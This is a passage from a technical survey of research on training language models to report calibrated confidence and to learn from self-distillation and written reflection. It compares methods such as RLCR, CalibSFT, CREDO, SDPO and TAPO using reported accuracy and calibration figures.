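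Most of the improvement came from the reward, and only a small part from the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its responses from 249 tokens to 113.

Another test is whether the model's confidences are consistent with one another. If a model gives several different answers to a question with one right answer, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on new tasks, so it was still giving high confidence to contradictory answers.

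The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B, where ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after RLVR. Qwen3-8B improved less, with an ECE of 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after RLVR, and its AUROC reached only 0.58.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model state its confidence once, after it answers. The model may be well calibrated at that point because it has examined its answer, or only because it has learned which questions are hard. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by having the model state its confidence twice, before it starts to reason and after it has answered.

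The first number should match the model's success rate on the question, which the researchers estimate from 32 sampled responses. The second should match the correctness of the particular answer. For each number, the model earns a reward of 1 minus the squared distance between the number and its target. It also earns 1 if the answer is right.

The choice of target matters less for the first number, which the model states before reasoning, than for one stated after the answer. Before reasoning, the model can't distinguish one of its future answers from another, so the best report is its success rate p under either target. If it reports q, the average penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p) when the target is one answer's correctness and (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/32 when it is the success rate over 32 answers, so the second target is less noisy. After the answer, however, training towards the success rate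 teaches the model to ignore whatever it has noticed about that particular answer.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems. The table shows the models' average confidence before and after reasoning, split by whether the answer turned out to be right.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
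|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 78.0% | 78.5% → 83.5% | 62.6% → 54.5% |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 52.8% → 46.6% | 51.0% → 40.8% |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 64.1% → 81.3% | 51.4% → 54.0% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 42.9% → 46.8% | 37.2% → 33.9% |
| 30B, maths | 81.7% | 93.6% → 86.8% | 91.2% → 64.6% |
| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 89.0% → 64.8% | 88.8% → 50.4% |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 89.9% → 79.7% | 88.5% → 52.5% |
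| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 87.8% → 53.4% | 87.6% → 44.3% |

In all eight rows, reasoning lowered the model's confidence in wrong answers relative to right ones. On TriviaQA, the gap between the 7B model's confidence in right and wrong answers grew from 13 points to 27. This is direct evidence that working through a question gives the model information about its own answer, and that the confidence it states afterward uses some of that information. In one published example, a physics question, the 7B model calculated a result that matched none of the four options, assumed there was a typo, chose an option anyway and lowered its confidence from 80% to 30%.

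The 30B model became less confident in both its right and wrong answers, because it started out far too confident. Its average confidence across all GPQA answers fell from 89% to 59%, almost exactly its accuracy of 58%. On SimpleQA, its average confidence fell by half to 45%, which was still nine times its accuracy. The 7B model's average confidence on TriviaQA rose from 59% to 71%, overshooting its accuracy of 63%, partly because it also became slightly more confident in its wrong answers.

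The shifts in the 30B model were also large because the first number was a very poor forecast of success. It stayed between 87% and 94% on every test, although accuracy ranged from 5% to 82%. Finlay and colleagues had expected part of this problem. All responses to a question share the same success rate, so the reward for the first number varies little within a group, and the other rewards outweigh it. They therefore trained only the first number at the start, for 400 of the 500 steps in the 7B model but only 100 in the 30B model.

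When both numbers were used, the second was also better calibrated than RLCR's single number under the same training conditions. For the 7B model, ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.028 on maths and from 0.161 to 0.082 on TriviaQA. For the 30B model, the difference was small on maths (0.029 to 0.022) and large on GPQA (0.130 to 0.025). The maths figures make every method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used the maths test questions to choose which checkpoint to report.

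To test whether the pairing of targets was responsible, they swapped the targets. Calibration error rose on all three new tests for both models, for example from 0.111 to 0.256 for the 30B model on TriviaQA. On maths, the swapped version of the 7B model did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.024. They describe the swapped runs as 400 steps with one target followed by 100 with both. This matches the 7B model's schedule but not the 30B model's, so part of the rise in the 30B model's calibration error may come from the schedule.

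### Learning only from the numbers a model writes

Reinforcement learning can reward a stated confidence of 0.3 only if the model sometimes writes 0.3. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined the confidences that three open models state before this training. Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each answered a set of maths questions ten times. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered on the same few high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

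They prove that the average update to a value's probability is small if the model rarely writes that value. Suppose that a model's answers to some kind of question are right 40% of the time, and that it writes 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.4 in the other 2%. Averaged over many responses, the update that raises the probability of writing 0.4 is proportional to

0.02 × 0.98 × (average reward for 0.4 − average reward for 0.95)

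If the model wrote each value half the time, the first two factors would both be 0.5 and the average update would be about 13 times as large. The slope of the verdict reward shrinks near certainty for the same reason. The average update is small because the model seldom writes 0.4. In a group of eight responses, there is an 85% chance that none contains 0.4, in which case the model learns nothing about that value from the group.

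When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell, but it still used few different confidence values. Its confidence also fell too little on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This may explain why Damani and colleagues saw a smaller gain on Qwen3-8B than on Qwen2.5-7B, whose RLCR version used the whole range of confidence on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs may also have helped, since missing paragraphs are an obvious reason for low confidence.

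Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not rise during RLCR training, but their benchmark results don't fit well with this. Average AUROC on eight maths tests was 0.719 for the untrained model and 0.824 after RLCR. The evidence for a lack of variety is stronger than the evidence that RLCR cannot teach discrimination.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a new confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% of the responses are correct, the correct ones get 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then pick equal numbers of examples for each confidence value, so the model learns to write all of them. The model trains on the confidence in every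 response, but on the reasoning only in correct responses.

These targets average to the true success rate, but they aren't the best confidence to report for each answer. A model that could perfectly tell its right answers from its wrong ones should write 1 or 0, not values like 0.8 or 0.3. CalibSFT is therefore better understood as a way to widen the range of confidence levels the model states, which RLCR can then correct.

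| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Fine-tuning alone made the model worse at ranking its answers outside maths, but reinforcement learning reversed this. Four other reinforcement-learning methods also produced better calibration when they started from CalibSFT. On the non-maths tests, the Brier score was 0.311 with RLCR alone and 0.232 with fine-tuning followed by RLCR, slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

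### Reading confidence from probabilities instead of text

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) attribute the narrow range of numbers to having the model write its confidence. When a model writes a number, it samples one value from a distribution, and this randomness raises the expected penalty. If the model is equally likely to write 0.5 or 0.9, its average report is 0.7, but its expected squared error is 0.04 higher than if it always wrote 0.7. Training can remove this extra error by making the model settle on one number for each response. This would be harmless if different responses got different numbers, but in practice they share a few. On maths tests, there were only 15 distinct cut-off points in an RLCR model's confidence for deciding which answers to accept.

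Their method, CREDO, adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model reaches the point where it would state its confidence, and the software computes

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

This is close to P(True), except that the tokens have no other use and the model trains on them throughout. The number varies smoothly with the network's weights, so the training algorithm can calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would affect the squared error. With a written number, the only training signal is the reward for the sampled value. When training the answers, CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome differed from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes or unexpected successes.

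The table shows single training runs of Qwen3-8B on maths.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, written number | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.837 |
| RLCR, average over possible digits | 68.2% | 0.164 | 0.180 | 0.855 |
| Special tokens, trained by reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.869 |
| Digit average, trained directly | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.218 | 0.671 |
| Plain GRPO with a separate confidence output | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.111 | 0.902 |
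| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.088 | 0.933 |

The second row replaces RLCR's written number with the average of the digits it might have written, without retraining. Ranking improves a little and calibration hardly changes, so sampling noise accounts for only a small part of RLCR's error. The next two rows each keep only one of CREDO's two components, and both are worse calibrated than RLCR. The special tokens help only when combined with direct training.

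The most informative comparison is with the method in the fifth row, which uses ordinary GRPO for the answers and trains a small extra output with cross-entropy to predict whether each answer is right. It achieves most of CREDO's calibration without a confidence term in the reward. CREDO's remaining advantage comes partly from higher accuracy, which fell when Fan and colleagues removed the extra weight on surprising outcomes. The comparison suggests that direct supervision on correctness labels, the approach of Kapoor and colleagues, is still hard to beat on the training tasks.

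CREDO kept its calibration advantage when the researchers tested maths-trained models on code and code-trained models on maths. Its practical drawback is that the model no longer writes out its confidence as a number. It writes one of two special words instead, and the software has to read the token probabilities and display the number.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

A model can be uncertain about a step in its reasoning and still state high confidence in its answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to use that uncertainty by having the model state two confidences, one in its reasoning and one in its answer. The method doesn't extract hedging phrases from the text, so it depends on the model reporting its uncertainty as a number. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is right,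 and with the square of the reasoning confidence if the answer is wrong.

The added penalty removes the guarantee that honesty pays best. With both parts of the penalty at full weight, the best stated confidence in an answer with probability p of being right works out at

p / (1 + p(1 − p))

For p = 0.7 this is 0.58. So the reward favours understating confidence, by an amount that depends on the weights the developer chooses. This may help on new tasks, where models tend to be overconfident, but it would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

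On six tests outside maths, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC, while its AUROC was 0.54 with both. RL-ARC lowered the model's confidence to a more suitable level but did not help it tell which answers were wrong. The model's Brier score with RL-ARC, 0.26, was still slightly worse than it would have been if the model had always stated 50% confidence. Qwen3-8B did better, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.69 and ECE falling from 0.22 to 0.17.

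### Agreement with internal uncertainty

*RLMF* (2026) ranks a model's answers by how well the model judges itself and uses that ranking in training. The judgement counts as good when the stated confidence matches the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct.

Suppose a model has learned a false date and gives it every time. Its internal uncertainty is low, so "95% sure" is a faithful report, and a method that rewards faithfulness would not correct it. RLCR would penalise the same report by 0.95², or about 0.90, because the answer is wrong. Faithful reports prevent a model from sounding certain when its answers vary from one attempt to the next, but they produce calibration only if the internal uncertainty is calibrated.

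### What RLCR costs in accuracy

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR matches the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, and they give a proof that the calibration term need not reduce accuracy. Other groups have found a loss of accuracy. The table compares the two rewards in each group's own experiments.

| Comparison | RLVR | RLCR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
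| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, maths | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, maths | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, maths | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | −2.8 |
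| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, maths | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, GPQA after maths training | 59.9% | 42.8% | −17.1 |
| Salesforce, Qwen3-8B, science | 74.5% | 65.8% | −8.7 |

The Salesforce figures come from the developers of CaOPD, a self-distillation method, who used plain GRPO for the comparison. On the tasks used for training, most of the other losses are under three points. Fan and colleagues averaged three training runs and found losses of 2.4 and 2.8 points. Each is just under two standard errors, so they could be due to chance, though that is unlikely.

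Training details seem to matter as much as the reward. Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the same maths collection, but one group found a gain of 1.2 points and the other a loss of 2.4. RLCR may even help on unfamiliar tasks. Lee and Lee found that ordinary RLVR on maths reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on other tests from 51.4% to 47.2%, while RLCR left it at 51.0%.

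The 17-point loss on GPQA probably has a separate cause. A closely related method, which rewards the same kind of confidence but uses the success rate as its target, scored 58.8% under the same conditions. Damani and colleagues had seen a similar drop in a maths model they fine-tuned on written analyses before RLCR. That model often worked out the right answer to a non-maths question and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a short instruction to the prompt raised its accuracy on new tasks from 43.8% to 49.8%. The 30B model had also trained only on problems with numerical answers, and GPQA requires a letter, but Finlay and colleagues don't say whether it made the same mistake.

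The proof doesn't rule out losses like these, because it shows which behaviour maximises the reward, not which behaviour limited training will reach. One reason to expect a loss is that the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2q, so the model gets a weak signal on the questions it finds hardest. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly restores that signal, but Damani and colleagues removed the division to help calibration. None of the comparisons tests whether a larger weight on correctness would recover the lost accuracy.

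Developers can also reward correctness and calibration separately. DCPO, which Ma, Wen and colleagues propose in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, applies the correctness reward to the answer's tokens and the calibration reward to the confidence report's tokens. In Fan and colleagues' maths comparison, its accuracy was 72.2%, above both RLCR and plain GRPO, but its ECE of 0.217 was worse than RLCR's 0.159. Another option is to train the answers first and the confidence afterwards. Damani and colleagues tried this by training only the analysis and confidence of a completed RLVR model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% on HotpotQA and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. A similar two-stage method did much better in Wang and colleagues' tests. Its AUROC on maths was 0.81, with no loss of accuracy, and its ECE on other tasks was lower than RLCR's.

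## Reflection on past attempts as the teacher in self-distillation

Even when a reward depends on stated confidence, the model gets only one number for a whole response. If its program crashes, that number is low, but it doesn't convey what the error message reveals about the cause. In self-distillation, a copy of the model acts as the teacher and rereads the attempt after seeing the error message. The changes in its token probabilities show which parts the model would now write differently.

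In this self-check, the model's judgement is spread over the tokens of the answer rather than given as a verdict or a number. Later methods add a written reflection, in which the model explains where an attempt went wrong. Whether training teaches the model to write such reflections depends on where they are placed.

### Scoring the same answer twice

The method that most of this work builds on is SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed for tasks such as programming. One training step goes as follows:

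1. The model, in the role of student, answers a question several times.
2. A program checks each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The same model, in the role of teacher, receives the question and the feedback. The software places the student's original answer after this prompt and computes the probability of every token in it. The teacher writes nothing new.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

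If one of the student's other answers to the question was right, the teacher's prompt can include that answer as a sample solution. The loss for one answer is

L(θ) = sum over t of KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ stopgrad[π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t)] )

Here x is the question, y is the student's answer, y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and f is the feedback. π_θ is the model with weights θ, and π_θ(· | ...) stands for its probabilities for the next token, given the text after the bar. The two distributions come from the same model and differ only in whether f is in the prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

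KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v)/q(v))

It is zero only when p and q are identical. The "stopgrad" makes the training software treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed. Without it, an update could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

This form is called reverse KL because the student's distribution comes first, while classical distillation puts the teacher's first. The student's probabilities weight the sum, so the loss is large where the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher assigns very low probability. It is milder where the student assigns low probability to a token that the teacher assigns high probability. If the teacher gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the student gives one of them probability 1, the reverse KL is ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas with the distributions in the other order it would be infinite.

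### One wrong step

In an example from the paper, a user asks Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's function returns `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model re-scores its answer with this feedback in the prompt, most of the token probabilities hardly change, and the clear change is at the end of the range.

The paper shows this as a colour map, so the following probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic. They are for the next token after `range(1, n`, with "+ 1" treated as a single token.

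| Next token | Student | Teacher, with feedback | ln(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "+ 1" | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| ")" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.08 |

The loss at this position is 0.9 × 1.504 − 0.1 × 2.079 = 1.146. It is zero at a token such as `def`, where the student and teacher give the same probabilities. The last column is the advantage that SDPO gives each possible token, so "+ 1" becomes less probable and the closing bracket more probable. GRPO would give every token of the failed answer the same negative advantage, including the correct ones.

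The loss at this position is zero when the student gives "+ 1" a probability of 0.20 without reading the feedback. But "all numbers from 1 to n" would normally include n, so the question alone doesn't justify that probability. This difference in information is one way self-distillation can make a student overconfident.

### What the re-scoring achieves

On 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was whether an answer was right or wrong, and the teacher relied on the student's own correct answers. Averaged over two models, SDPO scored 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although SDPO did worse on biology with both models.

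The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback. SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the problem. One experiment used nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts. On most of them, the teacher at first produced no correct solutions, even with feedback. Repeated SDPO updates on a single problem still led to a solution in 53.2% of runs within 2,750 attempts, compared with 41.5% for sampling from the unchanged model. Evidently, the model could identify errors in an attempt before it could write a correct one.

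The teacher also has to change slowly or not at all. When it was always an exact copy of the current student, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. A teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%, and one whose weights followed a moving average of the student's reached 49.3%.

The paper's comparison of different kinds of feedback is its most relevant result on confidence. Accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the student's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the teacher's prompt lowered accuracy to 44.5%, because it biased the teacher towards repeating that attempt. It also lowered the student's entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, from 0.38 to 0.23. The student became more certain of its tokens but less accurate, which is a reason to check its calibration.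 Hübotter and colleagues report accuracy, response length and entropy, none of which measures calibration.

### Reflections kept as lessons

SDPO gets much of its signal from correct solutions, so it struggles when the model almost never succeeds. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this by allowing one attempt per question, which left the teacher with no solutions from other attempts. SDPO's accuracy dropped substantially on FINER, a task of labelling items in financial filings. The error message from a failed attempt often doesn't show which decision caused the failure.

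The RESD method has the model diagnose its failed attempt in words before it acts as teacher. To do this, the student model gets a different prompt, which contains the question, the failed attempt, the feedback and a "playbook" of lessons from earlier failures. It writes a diagnosis and marks each lesson as helpful, harmful or neutral for this attempt. The model then adds new lessons to the playbook, and the software deletes any lesson with at least as many harmful marks as helpful ones. The teacher re-scores the attempt with the diagnosis, the playbook, the feedback and any stored correct solution in its prompt. The student's prompt includes none of these, so the reflection serves only as context for the teacher.

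One of their tasks was to write a program that accepts a row of coloured symbols if it contains the sequence BRBR. The model worked on it over four consecutive updates:

- The first program referred to a state that did not exist and failed every test. The reflection drew the rule that every branch must lead to a declared state.
- The second passed 84% of the tests but rejected rows that began with another colour. The new lesson was to skip such symbols.
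- The third passed 96% but could loop forever when the row ran out. The playbook gained a separate rule for that case.
- The fourth passed every test.

On this family of tasks, Qwen3-4B solved 0.4% of the test problems before training, 1.0% after SDPO and 35.8% after RESD. RESD also scored higher on two tasks about simulating bouncing objects, but its scores were still low, at 4.3% against 1.0% and 7.3% against 2.0%. On FINER, where the model often succeeds without training, RESD scored 53.7% and SDPO 40.9%. Most of that gap has little to do with reflection, because a version of SDPO that also trained on the model's own successful attempts reached 50.3%.

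The written diagnosis mattered most where success was rare. On the symbol tasks, the average share of tests passed was 77.0% with the full method and 51.4% without reflection. On FINER, removing reflection lowered the score by only 1.2 points. RESD also improved faster than GRPO early in training, though it made one attempt per question and GRPO made eight. On one of the bouncing-object tasks, however, RESD's accuracy later declined. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with RESD and switching to GRPO once successes are common enough. They measured accuracy but not calibration, so the gains don't show whether the model's confidence became more reliable.

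### Pressure on sound steps

In the Python example, the feedback was short and specific, and the teacher's predictions differed from the student's at the mistake. When the teacher's prompt contains a complete solution, the differences are less precisely targeted at errors. *Beyond Imitation* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) split wrong answers to science questions at the first sentence containing an error. Under SDPO, the average divergence per token was higher in the sound reasoning before that sentence than in the sentence itself, on all three question sets examined.

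The likely reason is that a teacher that has just read one solution assigns higher probability to that solution's approach and wording. When the student produces a different valid solution, training then lowers the probability of correct steps. Zhao and colleagues think this narrows the model to a few solution patterns, which would help explain why SDPO's accuracy collapsed late in some of their longer training runs.

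Their method, ROSD, uses reflection to decide both what the teacher reads and where the loss applies. For each wrong answer, the reflector sees the question, the wrong answer and the shortest correct answer from the same group. It writes a corrective idea and quotes the sentence with the first error. The teacher's prompt contains the corrective idea but not the correct answer. The software finds the quoted sentence in the student's answer and sets the loss to zero for everything before it:

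L(θ) = sum over t of m_t × JSD(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

The mask m_t is 0 before the quoted sentence and 1 from that sentence onward. If the software can't find the quote, the loss covers the whole answer. For a correct answer, the reflector summarises the key idea, and there is no mask. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two.

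The table gives average accuracy on four science subjects and tool use. The last two columns show ROSD with the raw solution in place of the reflection, and ROSD without the mask.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO | ROSD | No reflection | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 69.9% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 50.3% | 53.4% | 51.0% | 52.3% |

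The mask alone, with a raw solution in the teacher's prompt, beat SDPO by less than a point on two models and trailed it by two points on the third. The reflection alone helped the two smaller models, and combining it with the mask gave the best results. On Qwen3-8B, the gain over SDPO was only one point on average, and SDPO was better in physics and biology.

ROSD depends on the model finding its first error by comparing its answer with a correct one. If the model quotes a sentence that comes after the real error, the mask removes the tokens that need correcting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that finding the error may be less reliable on ambiguous or highly specialised problems. Besides accuracy, they measured the variety of the model's answers, and ROSD kept more variety in wording than SDPO. Variety matters to confidence estimates based on repeated sampling, but a model can give varied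 answers and still be badly calibrated.

### Reflection with only right or wrong to go on

In *ReTeach* (Tang, Li and Yu, 2026), the model gets neither the correct answer that ROSD's reflector needs nor the informative error messages that RESD works best with. When the student's answer is wrong, the teacher reads the question and all the failed attempts so far, writes a reflection and tries again. A checker marks the new attempt, and the process stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds, usually two.

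The teacher then re-scores the student's original answer with the failed attempts and the last reflection in its prompt, but not the successful retry. The retry tests the reflection. If the retry succeeds, ReTeach gives the example its own weight in the loss, and it can reduce or remove the weight of examples that stay unsolved. Like ROSD, ReTeach uses the reflection only as context for the teacher.

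A successful retry is weak evidence that the diagnosis was right, since the model may have just been luckier. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, at least one of two fresh attempts will succeed in 1 − 0.6² = 64% of cases without any reflection. To isolate the effect of reflection, Tang and colleagues removed the reflections but kept the retries, and accuracy on physics questions fell from 64.2% to 62.9%. Results with the full method varied by about one point between training runs, so the benefit of the written reflection is plausible but small.

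Averaged over six tests in maths, science and tool use, Qwen3-8B scored 61.9% without this training, 64.1% with GRPO and 65.5% with ReTeach. RESD scored 62.7%, though it is suited to tasks with rare successes and detailed error messages, unlike these tests. A third round of reflection added only 0.1 points on physics. The reported results are again accuracies, so they don't show whether the student's confidence became more or less reliable.

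### Context or target

RESD, ROSD and ReTeach all have the model write about its mistakes, but none of them trains it to do so. If r is the reflection, the teacher's side of the loss is

stopgrad[π_θ(· | x, r, y_<t)]

The reflection serves only as context for the teacher. Training changes the probabilities of the tokens in the student's original answer y, so no update makes a good reflection more likely or a bad one less likely. When a reflection blames the wrong step, training moves the student towards the probabilities of a teacher given the wrong diagnosis, and does not correct the reflector. ReTeach can exclude reflections that didn't lead to a successful retry, but this only filters the training data.

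The model's reflections may still change as a side effect of training, because the student and the reflector share weights. After training, the student answers in one pass, and any improvement should show up as fewer mistakes. The training gives the model no direct practice at telling a user whether an answer is right.

The alternative is to train the model to produce the reflection itself. *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (Huang, Gao et al., 2026) does this for maths with a method called TAPO. The model sees a question with one of its wrong solutions and one of its right ones. To write a new solution, it identifies the first critical mistake, copies the wrong solution up to and including that mistake, explains what went wrong and continues correctly to the answer. A constructed solution might read "12 × 15 = 170. Wait, that product is wrong. It should be 180, so ..." The training prompt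 contains only the original question, so the model learns to make the correction without seeing a right solution.

TAPO gives a constructed solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not, and computes advantages among the constructed solutions separately from the ordinary ones. It also reduces the weight of tokens that the model would have been unlikely to write itself. The loss includes the copied mistake, so a constructed solution that reaches the right answer reinforces the mistake along with its correction. The ordinary reward works against this by lowering the probability of the original wrong solution. S²R avoided the problem by leaving the wrong attempts out of its fine-tuning loss.

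Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 45,000 examples to teach it the format and basic error analysis. The table shows the accuracy of single answers when all three methods started from this fine-tuned model. OPSD is a self-distillation method whose teacher reads a correct solution.

| Competition | Fine-tuned only | GRPO | OPSD | TAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 31.7% | 52.9% | 57.7% | 62.5% |
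| AIME 2025 | 23.8% | 46.9% | 43.3% | 46.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 14.4% | 28.8% | 24.2% | 31.5% |

TAPO was clearly better than GRPO on one competition, slightly better on another and level with it on the third. Without the initial fine-tuning, TAPO scored 8.5 points higher than GRPO on AIME 2024, but 0.8 points lower on AIME 2025 and 2.3 points lower on HMMT. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

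Training on reflections was not enough by itself to produce these gains. When Huang and colleagues used the same kind of constructed solutions for plain supervised fine-tuning, accuracy fell on all three competitions, for example from 23.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2025. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every correction equally, whereas the reward depends on whether the correction reached the right answer.

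A larger model also judged how the trained models corrected themselves on problems they solved only some of the time. Among responses that attempted a correction on AIME 2024, 63.4% of TAPO's found the error, explained it accurately and reached the right answer, compared with 52.0% of GRPO's. On HMMT, the figures were 36.8% and 33.8%. TAPO's right answers also needed correction less often. This is better evidence about self-checking than accuracy alone because it covers whether the diagnoses were right. But it leaves out answers in which the model noticed no error, and it doesn't measure calibration.

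### Rewarding reflections that lead to success

A model can also learn to reflect without examples of good reflections. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) gave a model a task and, if it failed, told it so and asked for a short reflection on what went wrong. The model could see the task and its failed attempt, but not a correct answer. It then tried again with the reflection in view. If the second attempt succeeded, they used GRPO to reward only the tokens of the reflection.

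They tested this on function calling, where the model chooses a software tool and fills in its parameters, and on Countdown, where it combines given numbers into an equation with a given result. The arrows show accuracy before and after training. The second-try figures include tasks solved on the first try, so the last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of tasks failed on the first try that the model solved on the second.

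| Model and task | First try | Second try | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, function calling | 66.4% → 72.2% | 69.4% → 77.3% | 9% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, function calling | 64.9% → 68.7% | 70.9% → 74.9% | 17% → 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, function calling | 47.5% → 52.9% | 50.2% → 56.0% | 5% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 6.0% → 34.9% | 10.2% → 45.0% | 4% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7% → 41.6% | 38.0% → 50.3% | 9% → 15% |

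Repairs became more common for all five, and the increase may understate the improvement because the tasks that still fail after training are probably harder on average. However, the experiment has no condition in which the model retries without reflecting, so it is unclear how many repairs came from simply trying again. The baseline is also the untrained model, and a comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks would show whether rewarding the reflection is better than rewarding the answer.

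The improvement on the first try is surprising, since the model has not yet written a reflection and training never rewarded an answer. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improved the model's reasoning in general. A simpler possibility is that some reflections contained the corrected answer or a rule for the task, so rewarding them also trained the model to solve the task. Scores on four general tests hardly changed, which shows that the training did little damage but is no evidence of a broad gain in reasoning.

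*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) rewards reflection for its effect on many tasks at once. The reflector reads a batch of attempts and rewrites the model's instructions, and its reward is the model's average score when it repeats the batch with the new instructions. *R³L* (2026) combines reflection and retry with supervised training on verified corrections, so that the model doesn't lose these skills during reinforcement learning. With Qwen2.5-7B, retries improved on the first attempt 73.9% of the time in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 36.5% of the time in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

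Bensal and colleagues measured only accuracy, and their reward could not have taught the model to estimate its chance of being right. The prompt for a reflection always states that the attempt failed, so the model practises explaining known failures and never has to judge whether an attempt failed. This reward would not penalize a model for finding fault with every attempt.

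## Why a better-informed teacher can make the student overconfident

When the teacher in self-distillation is given a worked solution, that solution justifies high confidence in the answer. The student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities from the question alone, so it can become as confident as the teacher without having the same evidence.

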